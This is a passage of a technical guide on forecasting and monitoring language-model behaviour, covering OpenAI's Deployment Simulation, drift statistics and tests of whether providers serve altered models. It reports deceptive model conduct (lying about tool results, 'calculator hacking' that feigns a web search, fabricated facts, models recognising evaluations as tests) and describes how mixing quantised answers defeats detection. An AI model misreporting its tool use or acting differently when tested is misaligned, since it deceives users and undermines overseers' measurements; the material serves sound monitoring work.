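### Replaying old conversations through a new model

A fixed prompt set covers only what its writers thought of. Deployment Simulation replaces it with real conversations, and is meant to predict how often a new model will misbehave before anyone uses it. The method appears in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published on 16 June, and in more detail in a paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It has five steps:

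1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message, which Williams and colleagues call the prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next answer, in an environment that imitates the live product.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
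4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of answers it flags as the forecast.
5. If the model is released, apply the same procedure to its real traffic and compare the result with the forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of the others. All came from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and the researchers removed identifying details. They left out business customers, traffic from other companies' software, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

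They tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine mostly concern deceptive or unhelpful conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last answer in each conversation, so its grading errors affect both the forecasts and the rates they are compared with.

Tests built from real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic. OpenAI gives a figure of 5.1% for simulated traffic. A fixed prompt set that looks like a test could therefore elicit behaviour that users never see.

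### How accurate the forecasts were

An operator deciding whether to release a model may want to know whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation method with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Across three successive releases, 13 of the 27 rates that both methods covered changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%). Over all 27 rates, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 20 and Challenging Prompts for 16.

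The lead looks real, but it rests on only 13 cases, and the same nine categories recur in each release. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism. No model produced an extremism violation on that set, so the set predicted no change each time. Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction of large changes 84% of the time.

Predicting the rates themselves is harder. Williams and colleagues measure the error by dividing the larger of the forecast and the real rate by the smaller, so forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of 2 if the real rate is 10. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecast that nothing would change would probably correlate strongly too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others.

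For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate than a forecast that reused GPT-5.2's real rates. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). The table shows five of the categories, with rates per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
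| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The average depends heavily on a few common kinds of misbehaviour. Excluding only fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead, so the result doesn't show that the previous rates are better either.

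Williams and colleagues emphasise that the simulation predicted new rates better than the previous rates did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. An operator can't use this pattern to choose between them before release, because it doesn't yet know which rates will change. A large forecast change isn't a reliable sign that the simulation is more accurate either. The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, but it also forecast that calculator hacking would fall far below its old rate, and the real rate more than tripled.

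Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is when the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. It was the only significant new form of misalignment the researchers know of in this traffic. A retrospective test showed that an automated search of simulated answers would have found it before GPT-5.1's release. However, the method's forecast of how common it would be in GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, whereas reusing the old rate would have been wrong by a factor of 3.

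Williams and colleagues also made only some of their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved their software after the release, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before looking at the real rates. After seeing those rates, they corrected two mistakes in the baselines that had both favoured the simulation. The simulation still beat the rates estimated from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but they say this no longer counts as a confirmed prediction.

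### Errors from the environment and from the prompts

Two things can make a simulation wrong: the simulated environment may differ from the live product, and the old prompts may differ from the ones the new model will get. To separate them, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4 after its release. Let r(5.4 → 5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prompts from GPT-5.2's traffic, and r(5.4) its real rate. Then

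r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [ r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4) ] × [ r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4) ]

The first bracket compares a simulation with reality on traffic from the same release, so it measures the error from the environment. The second changes only the prompts, so it measures the error from using old ones. If the environment halves the rate and the old prompts raise it by 20%, the forecast is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 times the real rate. If the old prompts double the rate instead, the two errors cancel and the forecast matches the real rate despite both.

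Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. This is encouraging, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released a few months apart. A new tool or a new group of users could change the prompts much more.

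Tools remain a problem because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another LLM imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. When the imitating LLM had no extra information, a separate model shown a real and a simulated continuation identified the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. Giving the imitating LLM the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services raised this to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI has since used simulation to compare models on such tasks. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding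 tasks, the model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

An operator can't measure the environment's error for a model it hasn't released. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives two partial solutions. It measures the error for the previous model by replaying GPT-5.5's traffic through GPT-5.5, and finds a median factor of 1.2. It also compares GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated rate with GPT-5.5's simulated rate rather than its real one. The ratio between the simulated rates is correct only if the environment changes both by the same factor.

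In the GPT-5.6 comparison, OpenAI predicted about the same overall level of disallowed content. Only two categories changed significantly. Sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and harmful mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI did not correct for testing several categories at a 10% significance level, so one of these changes could easily be due to chance. It also couldn't check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation software too much to compare them with the new measurements. An operator who wants to check forecasts later should keep the old version of its measurement software.

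### What the simulation can't cover

The method can only find behaviour that appears in the sampled conversations. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

The simulation also stops after one answer. If a new model is friendlier, users may confide in it more and their later prompts will change, but the replayed prefixes still come from conversations with the old model. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

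Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Forecasts from the public conversations correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Outside researchers usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although this difference could be due to chance.

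An error factor of 2.44 is too large to detect most changes between releases, but small enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs in 1 of 1,000 answers from one that occurs in 1 of 100,000. A company with little traffic could use public conversations in the same way for a first estimate, if its users resemble the people in those conversations.

### Does the evaluation set resemble the traffic?

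Many operators will keep a fixed prompt set anyway, because it costs little to run and is easy to repeat. They can at least check how closely it matches what users ask. In the invented example, a set with equal numbers of ordinary and sensitive prompts would give a flag rate of 0.55% for January instead of 0.19%. Deliberately difficult sets overstate the rate in real traffic much more. GPT-5.1 produced hateful content on 15.9% of OpenAI's Challenging Prompts but in 0.038% of real answers, a ratio of about 420. Such a set is useful for comparing how models handle difficult prompts, but as the GPT-5.6 System Card warns, its error rates don't represent average traffic.

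Privacy rules may prevent developers from reading the traffic they want their evaluation set to match. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard et al., 2026) describes how Microsoft handles this problem for assistants in its office software. Inside a protected environment, an LLM labels each request on 17 dimensions, such as the user's intent, the formality of the language and the subject. Software adds four more that need no judgment, such as the number of words. Only the labels leave the environment, and developers compare their distribution with the distribution of labels on the evaluation set.

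For each dimension, the system calculates a distance d between the two distributions. It then shuffles the evaluation set's shares among the labels many times and takes the average distance, d₀. The alignment score is

alignment = max(0, 1 − d/d₀)

A score of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means the evaluation set matches the traffic no better than a random shuffle. With d = 0.2 and d₀ = 0.5, the alignment is 0.6. The overall score is a weighted average that gives more weight to dimensions experts consider important and less to those that largely repeat information from others.

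For requests to create Excel files, the set that Microsoft's developers had assembled by hand scored 0.284, while a new set of about 1,000 artificial requests, generated to match a week of traffic, scored 0.917. The higher score was expected because the system generated the new requests from the same label counts it then compared them with. On a scale from 1 to 5, an LLM judge's average rating for accuracy fell from 4.29 on the old set to 3.71 on the new one, and for reliability from 3.85 to 3.44.

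Levit and colleagues conclude that the old set had made the product look better than it was. This is plausible, since developers tend to write requests they expect the product to handle. But the paper doesn't report the same ratings for real requests, so some of the drop may come from the way an LLM writes. The artificial requests were convincing but not perfect. In a related test, another LLM told them from real ones with 54% accuracy, or 65% when given signs to look for.

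Alignment concerns only the prompts, so a set can match the traffic on every label while the model's answers get worse. The operator therefore still has to score the outputs. The labels can also help with scoring, because they divide traffic into the kinds of prompt needed for reweighting.

### How old a reference may be

An old reference describes prompts that users no longer send, so Microsoft's system creates new artificial requests every week. Williams and colleagues took some of their prefixes from a period of more than three months to average out seasonal differences, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next, although the largest differences were between models. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation.

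An operator should measure how much its rates normally vary from week to week before it attributes a difference to a new model. A single week may be unusual, for instance because it fell in the school holidays. Several recent weeks make a safer reference, and the spread between them shows how large an ordinary difference is.

The most convenient choice is a rolling reference, which always covers the period just before the current one. It adapts to new users and new uses, but it also adapts to faults. Suppose the violation rate starts at 1% and grows by 3% of its value every week. Week by week it goes from 1.00% to 1.03% to 1.06%, and after a year it reaches 4.65%. With 10,000 outputs a week, the step from one week to the next is never as large as one standard error, so a comparison with the previous week would probably never reveal the trend. Compared with the first week, the difference exceeds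 two standard errors by about the tenth week. (Looking every week also creates more chances for a false alarm, which the operator has to allow for.)

A fault that starts suddenly but stays small can enter a rolling reference in the same way. The routing error that affected Claude in August 2025 began on 5 August and got much worse on the 29th. On 28 August, a reference covering the previous two weeks would have contained only traffic from after the error began. It might still have revealed the sharp rise on the 29th, but not the weeks of smaller damage before it.

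Operators can reduce this risk by keeping a frozen reference alongside the rolling one, for example the outputs of the last certified version. A sudden fault should show up against both, and a slow one mainly against the frozen reference. The frozen reference also needs replacing when the policy changes, when correct answers go out of date or when its prompts no longer resemble the traffic. Before replacing it, people should review a sample of the new reference outputs, and the operator should record how far they differ from the old ones. If five successive replacements each accept a 10% rise in the violation rate, the rate ends up 61% higher, and only a comparison with the first reference will show the full increase.

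## Measuring the distance between two sets of outputs

After choosing a reference, an operator needs to measure how far the current outputs are from it. Two samples from an unchanged model almost never match exactly, so the operator also needs to know how much distance to expect from chance alone.

### Binned scores and categories

The population stability index (PSI) comes from banking, where lenders use it to check whether current borrowers resemble the people whose data went into a credit model. It compares the share of outputs in each bin. A bin can be a category, such as a topic, or a range of behaviour scores. If bin i contains a share pᵢ of the baseline outputs and qᵢ of the current ones, then

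PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

For a continuous score, Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* describes the common practice of using about ten bins, each with roughly 10% of the baseline.

Suppose full answers, partial answers and refusals made up 50%, 30% and 20% of a chatbot's outputs in the baseline, and make up 40%, 30% and 30% now. The drop in full answers adds −0.1 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 to the population stability index, and the rise in refusals adds 0.1 × ln(1.5) = 0.041, for a total of 0.063. Both shares changed by ten percentage points, but refusals add more because they started from a smaller share. If a bin is empty in only one of the two sets, the index is infinite, and the operator has to merge bins or use another measure.

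The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem by comparing both sets of shares with their average, mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2:

JSD = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ)

In the example, the averages are (0.45, 0.3, 0.25) and the divergence is 0.008 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The divergence ranges from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69. For small changes, the PSI is about eight times the divergence, so the two measures usually rank them in the same order but need different alarm levels.

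### Why a fixed alarm level fails

*Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) lists the usual rules of thumb: a PSI below 0.10 means little shift, and one above 0.25 means a significant shift that requires action. Yurdakul points out that people use these thresholds without considering error rates.

Chance has a large effect on the index in small samples. With B bins, n baseline outputs and m current ones, an unchanged model gives an average PSI of about

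(B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

If two sets of n and m outputs come from the same distribution, their PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where B is the number of bins. With 10 bins and 100 outputs in each set, noise alone therefore produces an average PSI of about 9 × 0.02 = 0.18, well above 0.1. Multiplying the 95th percentile of the chi-square distribution by (1/n + 1/m) gives the PSI that noise exceeds 5% of the time.

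| Outputs on each side (10 bins) | Average PSI from noise | Level that noise exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 |

With 100 outputs on each side, the PSI for an unchanged model would exceed 0.1 about 83% of the time and 0.25 about 19% of the time. With 10,000 on each side, a PSI of 0.05 would be clear evidence of a change but would fall below both thresholds. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) describes both problems in credit models and proposes a chi-square measure whose threshold depends on the sample size and the number of categories. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) cites earlier work that also recommends thresholds of this kind.

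The chatbot's index of 0.063 could therefore be noise or a real change, depending on the number of outputs. With three categories and 100 outputs in each set, the 5% significance threshold is 0.12, so the result could easily be chance. With 1,000 outputs in each set, the threshold is 0.012 and the change is almost certainly real.

### Distances for a single score

The PSI and the Jensen–Shannon divergence ignore the order of the bins. If outputs move from a toxicity of 0.1 to either 0.2 or 0.9, both measures can give the same result. The next two measures work on the scores themselves, without bins. Let F(s) be the share of baseline outputs with a score of at most s, and G(s) the same share for current outputs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two curves, and the Wasserstein distance is the area between them:

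D = maxₛ |F(s) − G(s)|

W = ∫ |F(s) − G(s)| ds

For samples of equal size, the Wasserstein distance W is also the average gap between scores of the same rank after both lists are sorted. Suppose the baseline scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If the highest score rises to 0.5, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance D is 0.25 and W is 0.025. If it rises to 0.9 instead, D is still 0.25 but W is 0.125. D depends on how many outputs cross a given score, and W also depends on how far they move.

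Neither measure is good at detecting rare violations. Suppose violations rise from 0.1% to 1% of outputs and nothing else changes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D, can't exceed 0.009, but with 10,000 outputs on each side it must reach about 0.019 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test would not detect the increase. Comparing the counts directly, about 10 violations before and 100 now, would leave little doubt that the rate had risen.

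*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to simple text features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. These features could distinguish five OpenAI models from their fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, including 2,000 reviews per model. The models differed widely, from the small text-ada-001 to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so this is weak evidence that the method would detect a subtle update.

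Testing several features also raises the false alarm rate. With ten independent features, each tested at 5%, an unchanged model would fail at least one test 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which Dima and colleagues use, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten features is tested at 0.5%.

### Distances between sets of embeddings

The centroid distance is 1 − cos(g, c), where g is the centroid of the baseline outputs and c is the centroid of the current ones. It increases when the outputs as a whole move in one direction, for instance towards a new topic, but it can miss a change in their variety.

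Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares pairs of outputs instead. It needs a kernel k(a, b), a function that is larger when two outputs are more alike. For embeddings, a common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖a − b‖²/(2h²)), where the width h determines how close two outputs must be to count as alike. With X and X′ drawn from the baseline and Y and Y′ from the current outputs,

MMD = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2·E[k(X, Y)]

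E stands for the average over pairs. If outputs resemble others from their own set more than those from the other set, MMD is positive. (Some papers call this quantity the squared MMD.) The energy distance uses ordinary distances and needs no width:

Energy = 2·E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

An operator can also train a classifier to tell baseline outputs from current ones and test it on outputs not used in training. If the sets have the same distribution, its expected accuracy is 50%. The classifier can discover for itself which differences matter, but it needs enough outputs for both training and testing. (The next section covers a neural network that learns a distance in a similar way.)

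To see how these measures differ, suppose every baseline output has the embedding (1, 0). In the first change below, all outputs move to (0.6, 0.8). In the second, half move to (0.6, 0.8) and half to (0.6, −0.8).

| Measure | All outputs move together | Outputs split in two directions |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | 0.40 | 0 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel with h = 1 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Energy distance | 1.79 | 0.99 |
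| Accuracy of an ideal classifier | 100% | 100% |

In the second case, every output has moved, but the centroid still points in the same direction. Something similar might happen if a chatbot began answering half of its users too bluntly and the other half too politely.

### The permutation test

For most of these distances there is no simple table of alarm levels. A permutation test works with any of them:

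1. Compute the distance T between the baseline and current outputs.
2. Put all the outputs in one pool, shuffle them, and split them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the distance between these two groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 1,000 times.
5. The p-value is the share of shuffled distances that are at least as large as T.

If nothing has changed, the labels "baseline" and "current" are arbitrary, so T should be similar to the distances we get after shuffling the labels. Suppose the baseline scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the current scores are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the distance is the absolute difference between the averages, here 0.6. There are 20 ways to split six scores into two labeled groups of three. Only the original split and the one with the labels swapped have a distance of at least 0.6, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, and with three outputs in each set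 even perfect separation isn't significant at the 5% level.

The test assumes the outputs are independent. Ten answers from one long conversation resemble each other for reasons unrelated to any change in the model, so the operator should keep them together when shuffling or sample just one of them.

### The matched bootstrap for centroids

A permutation test has to run again for every new batch. An operator with a fixed baseline may prefer to calculate one threshold in advance, but the threshold has to account for both sample sizes. In *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), the centroid of 500 approved samples of an agent's written reasoning serves as the baseline for its latest 100. The threshold comes from a matched bootstrap:

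1. Draw 500 embeddings at random from the baseline, with replacement, and compute their centroid.
2. Separately draw 100 embeddings from the same baseline, also with replacement, and compute their centroid.
3. Record the distance between the two centroids.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and set the threshold at the level that 5% of the distances exceed.

Splitting a baseline of 500 outputs in half and measuring the distance between the halves gives too low a threshold for comparing the full baseline with a sample of 100. The noise in the distance between the halves is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008, while the noise in the real comparison is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012, which is 50% more. Embeddings have many dimensions, so the noise in individual dimensions largely averages out and the distance is almost the same in every repetition. A threshold slightly above the lower noise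 level is therefore below nearly every distance in the real comparison. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, this method flagged about 90% of unchanged agents instead of the intended 5%.

In the simulation, the matched bootstrap flagged all seven changed agents and none of the ten unchanged ones. But the embeddings were artificial and the changes were large, so the study is better evidence for the sample-size correction than for centroid distance as a detector. A permutation test wouldn't need this correction, because each shuffled split keeps the original sample sizes.

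### Model Equality Testing

Companies that sell access to a language model can change it without telling their customers, for example by quantising it (storing its parameters less precisely to save memory). *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses MMD to test whether a provider's outputs have the same distribution as the original model's.

Their test compares only answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts can't hide a difference between models. They tried three main kernels:

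- The one-hot kernel is 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise.
- The all-substrings kernel counts the sequences of tokens that two answers share.
- The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token.

The Hamming kernel counts the positions where two outputs have the same token. If each word is one token, "the limit is five" and "the limit is ten" match at three positions. The one-hot and all-substrings kernels can detect any difference, given enough samples, but long answers are rarely identical, so small samples contain few matches for the one-hot kernel to count. The Hamming kernel cannot detect some differences. If one model writes "yes yes" or "no no" and another writes "yes no" or "no yes", each half of the time, every position has the same distribution under both models and the distance is zero.

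The Hamming kernel nevertheless worked best in simulations. The researchers used 25 prompts asking for a continuation of a Wikipedia passage, with an average of ten answers per prompt from each side and up to 50 tokens per answer. The test's power, which is the probability that it detects a difference that exists, had a median of 77.4% across several kinds of modification. Power varied greatly between models, as the table shows for five of them.

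| Model | Watermarked | Quantised to 4 bits | Quantised to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds to its text so that it can recognise the text later. At a 5% false alarm rate, a power of 6% or 8% is barely better than chance. The test also had little power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit parameters. It detected a complete swap of one model for another much more easily, with 100% power for nearly all pairs. The only exceptions were within the Llama family.

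More samples increase the test's power. In a harder version of the test, which compared characters instead of tokens, going from ten to 50 answers per prompt raised the power to detect 8-bit Llama 3 8B from 30% to 96%.

In summer 2024 the researchers tested four Llama models at nine providers, using 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where customers can call a model). They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from Meta's published model at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. They flagged eleven: all four at Amazon Bedrock, all four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks AI. Each test cost less than a dollar.

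A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. Together AI's four endpoints passed, although the company had disclosed that it used quantisation. In this stricter set-up, the test's power to detect 8-bit quantisation was 0% for Llama 3 8B and 12% for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that no provider received the results before publication.

### Where tests on text lose power

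Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested such methods against providers that try to avoid detection. The Hamming test's power stayed below 20% for smaller models quantised to 8 bits. This result fits the low figures for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in the table above, but not the 79% for Llama 3 8B.

For larger models, where the test had worked well, a provider could hide the substitution by using the quantised model for only some of the answers. When 20% of the answers came from the quantised model, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. This happens because MMD is the squared distance between the average features of the two sets. If a share s of the answers comes from another model, the average moves only s times as far, so MMD falls to s² of its full value. At 20%, MMD is 4% of its full value, and the tester needs roughly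 25 times as many samples to compensate.

Accidental faults can cause the same problem. The routing error of August 2025 initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that share, MMD would have been only 0.0064% of what it would have been if the error had affected every request.

Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell the answers of quantised models from those of the original models. They used four language models, two kinds of quantisation and four encoders, with 10,000 training texts from each version. All 32 accuracies were between 48.7% and 51.7%, which is consistent with guessing. In earlier work they cite, similar classifiers were about 98% accurate at telling different models apart and about 80% accurate at telling larger models from smaller ones in the same series.

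The same paper argues that tests on outputs can wrongly flag honest providers. The researchers had Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B answer 100 prompts by always choosing the most probable next token, which should remove randomness. The providers' answers still never exactly matched those from the researchers' own computers. Differences in software and hardware probably explain this, since changing either one changed the token probabilities when the researchers ran a model themselves.

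This objection is serious for proving that a provider swapped the model. It matters less to an operator who wants to know whether users are receiving different outputs, since a new software version can change them too. For that operator, an alarm may be correct even if the provider didn't swap the model, but it doesn't identify the cause.

### Fingerprints of live endpoints

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors an endpoint for changes, whatever their cause. Every few hours, the system sends a fixed set of prompts several times and embeds the answers, which are only a few tokens long. The embeddings from 800 requests form one fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, the system computes the energy distance for each prompt and adds the results. Its permutation test shuffles answers only within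 each prompt.

The researchers tested the system on models they hosted themselves, taking one fingerprint an hour. The system detected a change of model family, a version upgrade, new inference software and 8-bit quantisation at the first fingerprint after each change. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It reported no other changes.

The fingerprint method detected quantisation quickly, whereas the classifiers failed. One likely reason is that the classifiers had to judge single answers to varied prompts, while a fingerprint combines hundreds of answers to the same prompts. For example, if a model starts answering a question with "Paris" 75% of the time instead of 60%, the change is easy to see in a hundred answers but impossible to see in one. The tests also used different models. Leshin and colleagues give only one example of quantisation, a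 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so their result doesn't show that the method works for quantisation in general.

On live services, the system compared providers of the same model, Kimi K2. In November 2025, almost every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm, while the endpoint of Moonshot, which created the model, showed no changes. In December the system flagged Parasail's endpoint, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. This confirms that the system can detect real events, but it doesn't show how many it misses. An endpoint like DeepInfra's may also vary all the time, for instance because requests go to different machines, in which case repeated alarms don't mean that the provider keeps updating it.

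### Counting nearest neighbours

MMD and energy distance compare every output with every other, so their cost grows with the square of the sample size. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, propose a cheaper test for small baselines. It pools the embeddings of n₁ baseline outputs and n₂ current ones, finds the k nearest neighbours of each baseline output, and counts how many of those neighbours are also from the baseline. If nothing has changed, the expected count is

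k · n₁(n₁ − 1)/(n₁ + n₂ − 1)

If two sets of 100 outputs come from the same distribution and k = 1, we expect about 50 baseline outputs (100 × 99/199) to have another baseline output as their nearest neighbor. A count of 75 would suggest that baseline outputs lie closer to each other than to the current ones.

In simulations with 250 points on each side, the test was the most powerful of five at detecting an increase in spread, but weaker than MMD at detecting a shift in the average. An older version, which also counts the neighbours of current points, almost completely failed to detect the increase in spread. When current points spread out in many dimensions, their nearest neighbours tend to lie in the compact baseline, so the low count for current points cancels the high count for baseline points.

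The same reasoning suggests that the test could miss a model becoming repetitive. In that case the current outputs become the compact set, and the baseline outputs' nearest neighbours will often be current outputs. The count then falls below its expected value, but the test raises an alarm only when the count is high. The simulations included only increases in spread. An operator should probably treat an unusually low count as a warning too.

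Zakharov and colleagues also tried the tests on embeddings of scientific abstracts written by people and by GPT-4. Most tests detected the difference with moderate sample sizes, but these two sets of abstracts differ more than the outputs of two versions of a model. The new test's built-in formula for p-values didn't keep the false alarm rate at the intended 5% on these embeddings. Shuffling the labels did, so operators should use a permutation test here as well.

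### Wording or meaning

String-based measures such as the Hamming kernel respond to any change in tokens, even if the meaning stays the same. If a model just adds "Sure" to the start of every answer, all the later tokens move by one position and the answers may no longer match at all. Embedding-based measures would react much less to an added "Sure", and more to a change of subject. But the earlier tests of negation and changed quantities showed that an encoder may give "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" almost the same embedding.

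The better type depends partly on the prompts. String comparison needs repeated answers to the same prompts, because two answers to different questions rarely have the same token in the same place. Embeddings can also compare two weeks of live traffic, but a difference may then come from the users rather than the model. None of these studies tests string and embedding distances on the same changes, so it isn't clear which has more power to detect them. With a fixed prompt set, an operator can compute both from the same answers. If only the string distance rises, the wording or formatting has most likely changed, though the operator should check a few answers for reversed advice or altered numbers.

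### When a significant difference matters

A p-value measures the evidence for a difference, not its size. With enough outputs, even a trivial change is statistically significant. Suppose the baseline and current sets each contain 100,000 outputs, with shares of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in the baseline and (0.495, 0.3, 0.205) in the current set. The p-value is about 0.01, but the PSI is only 0.00017, and a rise of half a percentage point in refusals may not justify any action.

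The size of a distance doesn't show whether the change is good or bad. Gao and colleagues compared MMD with accuracy on programming tasks and found a moderate relationship between the distance and the size of the accuracy difference (R² = 0.39), but the direction of the difference varied. For Llama 3.1 8B, the original at 32-bit precision solved 67% of the tasks. The Fireworks AI and Groq endpoints both failed the equality test on these prompts, but Fireworks AI's solved 68% of the tasks and Groq's solved 26%. The original at 16-bit precision, which the researchers also accepted as a faithful version, solved 39%.

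A change that is hard to detect may also be harmless, but an operator can't assume that quantisation is harmless for every model and task. Cai and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge benchmark before 8-bit quantisation and 77.8% after it. The smaller Llama 3 8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a mathematics benchmark.

An operator can interpret a distance by comparing it with distances whose meaning is known. The distance between outputs from two ordinary weeks shows how much normal variation to expect, and the distance to outputs from a deliberately worsened version shows how large a change a real fault can cause. Gao and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. They recommend reviewing outputs by hand when the distance is large.

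If the operator already knows which property matters, it can use that property as the kernel's only feature. For example, if the feature is 1 when an answer's code passes its tests and 0 otherwise, MMD becomes the squared difference between the two pass rates. A significant result then means that the pass rate has changed, but the test can't detect other changes, such as a change in tone.

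## Watching continuously without piling up false alarms

Testing an unchanged model's outputs every day at the 5% level produces, on average, about 18 false alarms a year (0.05 × 365). The chance of having none in the first two weeks is only 49%. If the model changes twice that year, about nine in ten alarms will be false.

Adding each day's outputs to the earlier ones and retesting the whole sample also raises the risk of a false alarm. After ten such tests, the chance of at least one is about 19%, and it approaches 100% if the testing never stops. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tried a common way of checking an LLM judge, which compares its scores with human labels over a rolling window and runs a 5% test after every new observation. This check raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In another experiment, 16 of its 60 supposed detections came before the change.

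Dividing the 5% by 365 would limit the risk for one year. But each day's test would then require much stronger evidence and would not use evidence from previous days.

### CUSUM

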